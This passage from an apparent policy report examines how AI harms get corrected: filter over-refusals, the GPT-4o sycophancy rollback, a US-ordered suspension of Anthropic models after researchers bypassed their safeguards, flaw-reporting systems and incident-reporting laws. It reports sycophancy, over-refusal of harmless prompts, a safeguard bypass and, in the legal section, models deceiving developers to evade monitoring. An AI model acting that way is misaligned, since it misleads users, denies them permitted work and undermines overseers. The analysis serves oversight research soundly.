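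Over-filtering also affected what the models could draw. When asked for a "mother", the filtered models drew older women, and one model had more trouble drawing playgrounds. A standard measure of image quality did not change significantly in most comparisons, so a developer who checked only that measure could easily have missed these effects.

Evidence about refusals in commercial products is weaker. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that Google tightened the filters in its Gemini app in late August without announcing it. Users complained that the app refused harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. Reviews written after the update pulled the app's average Play Store score down from 4.66 stars to 3.86. The drop suggests that many users were annoyed, but it doesn't measure how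 often the app refused harmless requests. Unhappy people are more likely to write reviews, and the update may have changed other things. The site also cites a tester who said the filters blocked harmless creative work while missing explicit images, but the tester posted that on 9 August, more than two weeks before the update, so it isn't evidence about the stricter filters.

Testing the filters on a fixed set of lawful requests would measure their actual refusal rate, and it would take far fewer requests than a test for rare failures. If a tester sends the same 3,000 requests before and after a repair, a rise in refusals from 1% to 2% would mean 60 refusals instead of 30, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The test is inexpensive and doesn't require anyone to generate illegal material.

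## Rolling back, restricting or withdrawing a model in use

A company that hosts its own model can restrict it or take it offline within hours, usually long before the company can fix it. In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to replace an overly flattering version of ChatGPT's default model with the previous one. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off all access to two new models on the day it received a US government order, and the publicly available one came back 19 days later. Withdrawing a model is the nearest equivalent to taking down a picture. It immediately stops both harmful and lawful uses. Few laws specify who may order a withdrawal or when it should end.

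### The range of corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list the measures open to a developer that discovers a danger after release. They had catastrophes in mind, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of the measures would also work on an image generator. (Their first author is not the O'Brien who led the study of biology filtering.)

| Correction | What the company does | Possible use on an image generator |
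|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Ban people who keep requesting nudes of real people |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests | Allow only a few edited photographs an hour |
| Limits on functions | Filter outputs or remove a feature | Switch off the editing of uploaded photographs |
| Limits on uses | Prohibit risky applications or supply a narrower model | Offer a version that draws only products for shops |
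| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power it off or destroy it | Take the generator offline |

A company can combine these measures, as X did in January when it limited both who could use Grok's image feature and what the feature would do. O'Brien and colleagues treat a return to an earlier version mainly as a fallback for customers to use while the company works on the newer one.

Much of their advice concerns preparation. A company should decide in advance what evidence would justify each measure and who may act on it. In one of their invented scenarios, a model begins hijacking other customers' requests at one in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off most users, and at about five the head of the security team shuts the model down without waiting for the chief executive, who is asleep. Emergency services that rely on the model also need a backup, and customer contracts should let the developer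 restrict the service without breaching a guarantee of availability. Otherwise the developer may feel pressure to bring a dangerous model back early.

Companies still have strong reasons to hesitate. Withdrawing a model breaks the products that other businesses have built on it, and those businesses may move to a competitor that takes fewer precautions. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when hardly anyone depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will act less readily when many customers depend on a model. They suggest, among other measures, a mutual insurance club, like those that shipowners use, to cover part of a member's loss from having to withdraw a model.

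### OpenAI goes back to the previous GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT had begun to praise almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

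By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong. Late that night, as a quick partial fix, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version first, and paying users were still waiting on Tuesday, The Decoder (2025) reported. Some people therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

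OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Before launch, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it. People who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it, so a company can't rely on complaints alone to find this kind of harm.

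The rollback was fairly easy because the fault was new and the old version was ready to use. It is less clear how much of the sycophancy the rollback removed. The old version probably had a milder form of it, since none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block future launches.

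A rollback works only if the company has an earlier version without the harmful ability. It would have helped less with Grok, because users were already asking it to undress people in photographs before xAI added one-click editing.

### A US order takes two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

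At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the directive cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

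The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

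The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government attached conditions about detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

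Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend, and the government has not published the directive. The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. By Anthropic's own description, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities. When someone gets past such safeguards three days after release, nobody can know at first how much of that ability the method unlocks.

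That argument supports a short suspension while experts check, but it gets weaker once they find that models already on sale can do the same things. An export control was also a poor fit for the problem, because it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring Anthropic's foreign engineers from it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

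Anthropic objected that one narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard across the industry would halt new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. The company had to comply first and argue afterwards, as happens with a mistaken copyright takedown notice. But such a notice usually removes a single item, while an overstated report about a model can cut off all its users.

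Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. According to Riegler and colleagues, the draft scores a bypass at zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result under similar conditions. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero. Governments may reasonably want someone other than the developers to have the final say over such a scale.

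### Who can order a model to stop

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system or service. None of the American ones empowers an authority to halt a system in operation. The legal basis of the June directive remains unstated. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to stop a model after certain incidents.

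China's rules come closest to combining takedown with repair. Under Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training the model, and report to the authorities. If the provider refuses to make corrections, or the case is serious, Article 21 lets regulators order it to suspend the service.

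A single illegal picture can therefore lead to a change in the model that made it, which neither American copyright law nor the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires. But Article 14 sets no test for whether the retraining has worked. The duty to retrain also depends on what a country makes illegal. Perez observes that China built these rules for information control, and a duty to retrain a model after it produces a sexual deepfake would also apply after it produces banned political criticism.

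Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power applies to the model itself, unlike the ban on nudification tools, which applies to AI systems.

The FTC has made companies delete models because of how they got the data. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, trained face-recognition software on customers' photographs without proper consent. A 2021 settlement gave it 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with that data. Under a 2024 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete photographs it had collected for facial recognition, along with any models derived from them, and stop using the technology in its shops for five years.

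Deleting only the photographs would have left each company with the software it had built from them. But outsiders can't easily confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model, so both settlements rely on the company's sworn statement. The same remedy could apply to a generator trained on private photographs taken without permission, but it would be hard to use against one that learned to make fake nudes from lawfully obtained pictures.

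A court can grant an injunction ordering a company or person to stop. In American federal courts, someone who wants one before trial has to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Courts can sometimes act quickly. In 2011 an English judge prohibited unidentified people from distributing intimate pictures taken from a woman's missing phone. But she had to know about the pictures and be able to bring a case, and the order couldn't undo what people had already shared.

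An injunction against a generator would also need careful wording, because the company would decide how to carry it out. Perez describes how Apple, when ordered to let apps link to outside payment pages, allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them. A judge held it in contempt. The Supreme Court has agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt for violating only the "spirit" of an order. If a court told a company to stop its generator from making sexual pictures of a particular woman, the company might block her name, but users could still make the pictures by uploading her photograph.

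Perez also had two language models classify incidents from a public database of AI harms. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents he analysed, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Courts stopped it in 41 cases, agencies in 58, private organisations such as the developer in 76, and platforms, cloud companies or automatic cut-offs in the other 66. Perez judged that a stop had been possible in 632 of the 972 incidents without one, but that some necessary means was missing. He attributed the gap to law or institutions in 506 of these and to technology in the rest.

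The last result is the least certain, because the two language models' answers on whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60% of incidents before Perez resolved the differences. He also classified deepfakes spread through platforms as a legal gap, though he acknowledged that reliable screening isn't technically feasible. The failures of image filters suggest that the gap for generators is technical as well as legal.

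### What withdrawal costs

Suppose again that a generator makes 100,000 harmful images a day and receives 10 million lawful requests. Withdrawing it would block 100 lawful requests for every harmful image prevented. A filter that stops 90% of the harmful images and wrongly refuses 1% of the lawful requests would block about 1.1 lawful requests for every harmful image prevented. If that filter were already working, withdrawing the generator as well would prevent the remaining 10,000 harmful images a day but would also block another 9.9 million lawful requests, or 990 for each image.

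Switching off only the harmful feature may be a good compromise while the company builds the filter. If the harmful images all came from a photo-editing feature that received 5% of the lawful requests, switching it off would block five lawful requests for each harmful image. These ratios aren't enough to decide the matter, because a fake nude does far more damage than a refused request for a birthday card. Full withdrawal makes sense if the company can't isolate the harmful feature, or if the tool has hardly any lawful use, as with most nudification apps.

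Withdrawing a hosted model stops its use everywhere, whereas the national blocks on Grok apply only in the countries that impose them. But withdrawal doesn't affect open-weight copies that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because restrictions on them would be "largely unenforceable". They advise developers to keep control of access and to make sure that any partner holding a copy of the model has agreed to withdraw it if necessary.

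A regulator that suspends an image generator could specify the tests that a repaired version must pass, including one for wrongful refusals. This would be a better way to end the suspension than negotiating after the fact. American regulators took a similar approach with the Boeing 737 MAX. They grounded it in 2019 without setting a date for its return, and later specified the corrections that every aircraft needed before it could fly again, including new software.

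Testers would need access to the model while it was closed to everyone else. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve a model's parameters and operating records when the government orders a stop. Deleting the model immediately would keep the developer from using it again, but would also destroy the evidence investigators need to work out what went wrong and whether the developer's other models have the same fault.

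## FLARE-AI and the reporting of model flaws by outsiders

Companies often learn about faults in their models from outsiders, as Anthropic did when Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5. A flaw report is a notice to a developer that people can make its system behave harmfully, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting system of the same name that lets someone send one form to many developers and databases. The researchers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Experience with ordinary software suggests that collecting reports will be easier than checking them and fixing the flaws.

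### From software bugs to model flaws

A flaw report describes behaviour that someone else can reproduce, whereas a takedown notice gives the location of an item. The report therefore has to state the system and version, the conditions that trigger the behaviour, how often it recurs, who is affected and which other models may share it.

How often a prompt produces a bad picture matters because the same prompt produces a different picture each time. A screenshot shows only that a bad picture appeared at least once. Three bad pictures in five attempts would call for a much faster response than three in 50,000.

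Software security researchers have worked with reports like these for about three decades. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before the details become public. If several makers share the flaw, a body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help them coordinate. Confirmed flaws receive a public number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Some organisations also pay for reports through bug bounty schemes. According to research that Longpre and colleagues cite, disclosure by outsiders makes companies release fixes much sooner.

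This procedure doesn't suit AI models well. A software bug usually recurs under the same conditions, but a model may fail only once in 20 attempts. Companies also update hosted models without users noticing, so a developer may be unable to reproduce a flaw reported last week. And many harmful outputs, such as biased answers or fake nudes, aren't security flaws in the usual sense, so bounty schemes often exclude them.

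*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper led by Shayne Longpre, criticised AI flaw reporting as fragmented. FLARE-AI follows that paper in accepting flaws of every kind. Its definition of a flaw covers any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or undesirable effects.

### Twelve reporting systems, five problems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Some belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and most of the others belong to security organisations or public databases. The researchers identified five recurring problems from the comparison and accompanying interviews.

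| Problem | What they found | What FLARE-AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right channel | Many AI researchers did not know the channels existed, and only 3 of the 12 allow anonymous reports | Lists 15 reporting systems and when to use each |
| Scope and categories | Some systems take only security flaws, others only incidents, and their categories don't match | Accepts all flaws and incidents, except those involving CSAM |
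| Missing details | Forms have between 7 and 53 fields, yet most record only the model's name | Has 6 required fields and up to 30 in all |
| Sharing | There is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors | Sends one report to several recipients |
| Illegal material | Only 1 of the 12 gives guidance on CSAM | Stops the report and directs the user to the authorities |

The lack of sharing is probably the most serious problem for generated images. If the same wording gets past the filters of three companies and someone reports it to only one, the other two remain vulnerable. The missing details also slow down repairs. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people can reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. A developer who knows only that "Claude" produced a harmful output may have to test many combinations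 to reproduce it.

Recipients also said they need to know whether a flaw is already public before they can decide which flaws to handle first. Only the CERT and Google forms collect this information.

The comparison is useful, but the people who made it were also designing FLARE-AI, a rival to the other systems they compared. They chose which categories of information to count, and FLARE-AI covered the most, with 22. That was one more than a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

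### One form, many recipients

FLARE-AI's form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves CSAM. The first two answers determine which later fields appear, so a person reporting an accident doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods. The software then produces a file that people and other programs can read. Reporters can download the file and handle the report themselves, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy. Otherwise, they can choose recipients from a list of dozens. FLARE-AI suggests the developers of any models named in the report, CERT for security vulnerabilities, and incident databases if harm has already occurred.

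Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the others came from safety groups, security bodies, incident databases, bounty platforms and policy organisations. Most of the form's fields are optional because people who file reports wanted it short, while those who receive them wanted more detail. Academics pointed out that a fault such as flattery can look trivial in one conversation but be serious across millions, so the form now has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society.

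Security researchers also tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They ran into ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers fixed. These sessions tested the form but not its effect on repairs. Everyone consulted was a specialist, and most of the organisations were North American or European, so it is hard to say how well the form would work for a teenager who has just learned that an app makes fake nude images of her classmates.

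A structured form can still produce an inconsistent report. The paper's sample report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but its description mentions only two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Because all three are OpenAI's, the report would still reach the right company. If they had belonged to different companies, software that sends reports according to the system field could have alerted the wrong one.

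### A harmless example

Suppose CardPress, an invented greeting card app, promises never to put brand logos on children's cards. A parent finds a phrase that makes the app add logos and files this report, using fields like FLARE-AI's.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Has it caused harm? | No |
| Could someone misuse it? | Yes, to put advertising on children's cards |
| Does it involve CSAM? | No |
| System | CardPress 2.1, phone app, used in Ireland on 3 November |
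| Expected behaviour | No logos on children's cards, according to the company's policy |
| Observed behaviour | A soft-drink logo on the child's lunchbox |
| Steps to reproduce | Choose "child's birthday" and type "a 1990s lunchbox" |
| Frequency | 31 of 50 attempts, and 0 of 50 without "1990s" |
| People affected | Children who receive the cards, and shops that print them |
| Severity | Low for one child, moderate if many shops print the cards |
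| Other systems | PartyPrint, which uses the same model: 28 of 50 attempts |
| Evidence | All 150 pictures, with session numbers |
| Plans to publish | In 30 days |
| Recipients | The makers of both apps and of the model |

The 50 attempts without "1990s" show that the word triggers the fault. PartyPrint's similar result suggests that the fault is in the shared model, so a new filter in CardPress would leave PartyPrint's customers with the same problem. A logo appeared in 31 of 50 attempts, so the true rate is probably between 48% and 74%, and the developer should see the fault within a few tries. The developer can run the same prompts again after a repair, but would need far more tests to show that the fault has become very rare.

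### When the evidence is illegal

This kind of report is much harder to make if the flaw is that a model produces CSAM. In many countries, possessing such images is a crime, even as evidence. Running the prompt 50 times to measure how often the model produces them would multiply the offence, and attaching the images to the report would distribute them. The developer would have a problem too, because American law requires AI companies to report and retain CSAM, as Kale and colleagues note.

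FLARE-AI therefore stops anyone who answers yes to its third question and tells them which authorities to contact. This protects the reporter but may keep the information from the people who could fix the model. Some of the experts consulted had suggested two reports instead. The evidence would go to an authorised hotline, and FLARE-AI would accept a second report with the model's name and a warning about the risk, but no prompts or pictures. That seems a better design. For a hosted model, the second report could include a session number so that the developer could find the output in its own records without anyone sending it.

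Somebody still has to test the repair, and American law lets hardly anyone except the police do so. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. Authorised testers could examine the fault directly instead of testing a substitute, such as whether a model can depict children wearing glasses. The proposal was not meant for members of the public who try to reproduce a fault at home, and there are good reasons to leave them out, since an offender could easily claim to be testing.

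### What happened to curl

Reports of flaws can also overwhelm the people who have to check them. The best-documented example is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that has an estimated 30 billion installations. The curl project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. During 2025 the project received more and more machine-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and it closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

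Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had tried milder measures first, according to the technical news site LWN. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He also shamed people publicly, which helped somewhat.

The false reports then almost disappeared, but the number of reports kept growing. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) described about twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all written with AI. Of these, 15 to 16% were real vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as in 2024, before machine-written reports became a problem. Ending the payments may have deterred some careless reporters, but better models are probably the main reason for the improvement, because people from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they had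 seen the same trend.

Accurate reports need more work than false ones because someone has to fix the flaws they describe. curl's maintainers were so tired by the summer that they accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while and reported no emergencies. But in October, curl had to bring forward a release after a report of a high-severity flaw, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. If that report had arrived in July, it would have had to wait.

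Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. This is reasonable for curl because over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. Public reporting would be a poor way to handle a prompt that reliably gets a model to undress people in photographs, since abusers could use the prompt before the developer had a fix.

On 5 November curl received 45 reports at once from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that curl had asked to join. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and applying its proposed fix without review would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

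Copyright takedown had a similar problem, with automated notices that were more accurate on average than those written by hand but too numerous for anyone to read. FLARE-AI could make such an overload worse by making reports so easy to send. If each report goes to 20 recipients who each spend 15 minutes on it, one report takes five hours of work, and 1,000 reports a week would occupy 125 people full time. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood the system and suggested software to group them by meaning, but the paper doesn't include that software in its list of design changes.

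### Thousands of reports and 217 fixes

OSS Scanner grew out of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners have used Claude models since April 2026 to look for flaws in important software. The flaws are in ordinary programs, not in AI models, but the project shows what happens when flaws become much easier to find than to fix.

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports on an analysis of the 2 November version by Patrick Garrity, who works at the security company VulnCheck. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger listed 5,276 flaws. Maintainers had fixed 217 (about 4%). Anthropic had reported another 4,866 that the ledger did not mark as fixed, and had yet to report the remaining 193. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming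 Findings* (2026) adds that the number of fixes had risen by only 15 since early September.

The figure of 217 is almost certainly too low. Anthropic (2026) puts the number of patched flaws at 629, out of 5,087 reported to 680 projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the larger figure includes flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to the report. It gives a rate of 12%, compared with 6% in May, when 97 of 1,596 reported flaws had patches (figures quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). The share patched therefore doubled while the number reported more than tripled. Both Anthropic, which sells models, and VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, have a commercial interest.

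Even by Anthropic's count, nearly nine in ten reported flaws had no known patch. Maintainers probably had not had time to deal with some of the reports, since Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger after early September. They may also have decided that many of the flaws were not urgent. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

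Disagreement about what counts as a flaw also explains why maintainers complain about the quality of Anthropic's findings while Anthropic reports that 94.2% are genuine. The 94.2% covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security companies had reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. In curl's batch, 41 of 45 reports (91%) identified some real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Similarly, an AI developer could reach very different conclusions about its flaw reports depending on whether it counted every odd output or only those that could hurt someone.

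Checking reports before sending them helps, but it limits how many anyone can send. In October, Anthropic wrote in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The company had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller search, says that it checks every finding before reporting it and that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 it reported. This is its own account, and 120 reports are far easier to check than 29,000.

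Flaws in AI models could be easier to fix than software bugs in one respect, because a company can update a hosted model for everyone at once, whereas a fix for curl protects only people who install it. But a programmer can usually remove a software bug completely once they understand it, and nobody has a dependable way to completely remove an unwanted ability from an image model.

### Sorting reports and protecting the people who send them

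Copyright law gives hosts a reason to remove material when in doubt, but an AI developer that ignores a flaw report usually risks only bad publicity. Developers are therefore more likely to ignore valid reports than to impose needless restrictions in response to false ones. The EU's duty to correct reported misuse of image generators should make ignoring such reports riskier.

A developer can handle more reports by reading the most promising ones first. Suppose 100 arrive each day and staff have time to read 30. Ten come from people whose past reports were right half the time, and 90 come from strangers who are right 11% of the time, as in curl's batch. Staff would find four or five real flaws by reading 30 reports at random, but about seven by reading the ten from known reporters first and then 20 of the others. Reputation should decide only the order of reading, because Google's trusted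 copyright senders were no more accurate than average and a newcomer may be the first to notice something serious.

Requiring a working demonstration no longer reduces the number of reports much, because AI can now produce a demonstration from a prompt or two, as Stenberg observes. The requirement still makes reports quicker to check. A developer could run the reported prompt 50 times automatically and have a person read the report only if the behaviour appeared. The developer would also have to check a sample of the rejected reports, in case the software missed the behaviour in some of them.

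Harsh penalties for bad reports would be a mistake, since most of the false reports to curl seem to have come from people who trusted AI tools too much. People who invent evidence to damage a competitor deserve a penalty, as in copyright law, but nobody should be punished for misjudging how serious a flaw is. A small deposit, returned for any report made in good faith, would discourage mass submissions better than bans do. It would also put off volunteers and anyone who needs to stay anonymous, so it suits paid bounty programs better than a public form.

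People who test in good faith also need protection. A tester who tries to get past a company's safeguards may break its terms of use and lose their account, or face a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues consider a safe harbour for such researchers essential. It would protect the person who reports, unlike the safe harbour in copyright law. A company can offer part of it by promising not to sue or ban testers who follow published rules, but protecting them from prosecution takes a change in the law.

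The usual objection is that abusers would claim to be researchers. Clear conditions would rule out most of these claims. They could require testers to use invented faces, as Li and colleagues did when they tested X's reporting forms, to make no more images than the test needs, and to report promptly and in private. Someone who had spent months making fake nudes of a colleague could not meet those conditions.

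Developers and testers will still disagree about whether some reports describe a real flaw, and each has a stake in the answer. At a public testing event at the DEF CON security conference, participants wrote reports about an AI model, backed by statistical evidence, and an independent panel settled the disputes. A similar panel could hear appeals from people whose reports a company has dismissed, but it would need its own way to limit the number of cases.

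## Incident reports that the law requires, and what they leave out

A few laws require AI companies to tell the authorities when a model has caused serious harm. California's and New York's laws are mainly about catastrophes, and neither would have required a report on the sexualised images Grok generated. The EU's AI Act arguably did require one, though outsiders can't check whether xAI sent it. Most other governments impose no such duty or attach no penalty to it. Hardly anyone is responsible for tracing many small harms to the one model ability that caused them.

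### Four duties compared

The AI Act has two main reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most powerful ones. Under both, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
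- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 sets fixed deadlines, but it will probably have little effect before December 2027 because the high-risk rules have been postponed. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the 2026 amendment, gives the delay as 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products.

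Article 55 already applies, but its only deadline for reports is "without undue delay". Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, as xAI did, accept deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The two American laws cover "frontier" models, which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and legislators rewrote it in March 2026 to match most of California's terms. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

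1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

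A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

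| | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55, and the code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for some providers | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
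| Deadline | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest harms | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Publicity | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Reports confidential, anonymised yearly summary | Reports confidential, anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Penalty for not reporting | Fines | Fines | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

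New York's reporting period also starts earlier than California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. In New York, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin once the developer has a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. This makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

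New York requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the state can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates' revenue. The office must review developers' reports. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office may ignore those reports.

### Would xAI have had to report?

Neither American law would have required a report about the Grok images. New York's was not in force, and California's took effect only after the images began to spread. More importantly, neither law covers harm from sexual images of real people, no matter how many women are affected.

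Article 73 would not have applied even without the postponement, because an image tool in a chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

The case for a report under Article 55 is much stronger. Turning a woman's photograph into a sexual image without her consent plausibly breaches EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The code gives signatories 15 days to report an incident of this kind. Musk responded publicly to the images on 3 January, so xAI knew of them by then. Its report to the AI Office would have been due no later than 18 January.

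xAI could have objected that Grok had not malfunctioned, since users asked for the pictures and received them. That is a weak objection, because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions. It could also have argued that a separate image model, too small to pose systemic risk, made the pictures. This objection is stronger, and it depends on technical facts that the company holds. The AI Office doesn't have to publish reports, so the public may never learn whether xAI filed one.

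Other reporting duties apply to individual pieces of content. American law requires companies to report CSAM that they find, and China's rules require AI providers to report illegal content. These duties would have covered some of Grok's pictures, but a company can comply with the American law by reporting thousands of images separately, without reporting that its model keeps making them.

### Many small harms with one cause

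Suppose a faulty AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, steals $2,000 from each of 600,000 people over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. The reporting laws in California and New York don't define "single incident", so it's unclear whether the developer has to report the thefts. It does if they all count as a single incident, but if each theft is a separate incident, the largest loss is $2,000 and the developer doesn't have to report anything.

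A broad reading would help with theft but not with fake nudes, because humiliation is not property damage and probably not a serious injury in the legal sense. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, who found related gaps. They found no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible, a gap that matters for intimate images.

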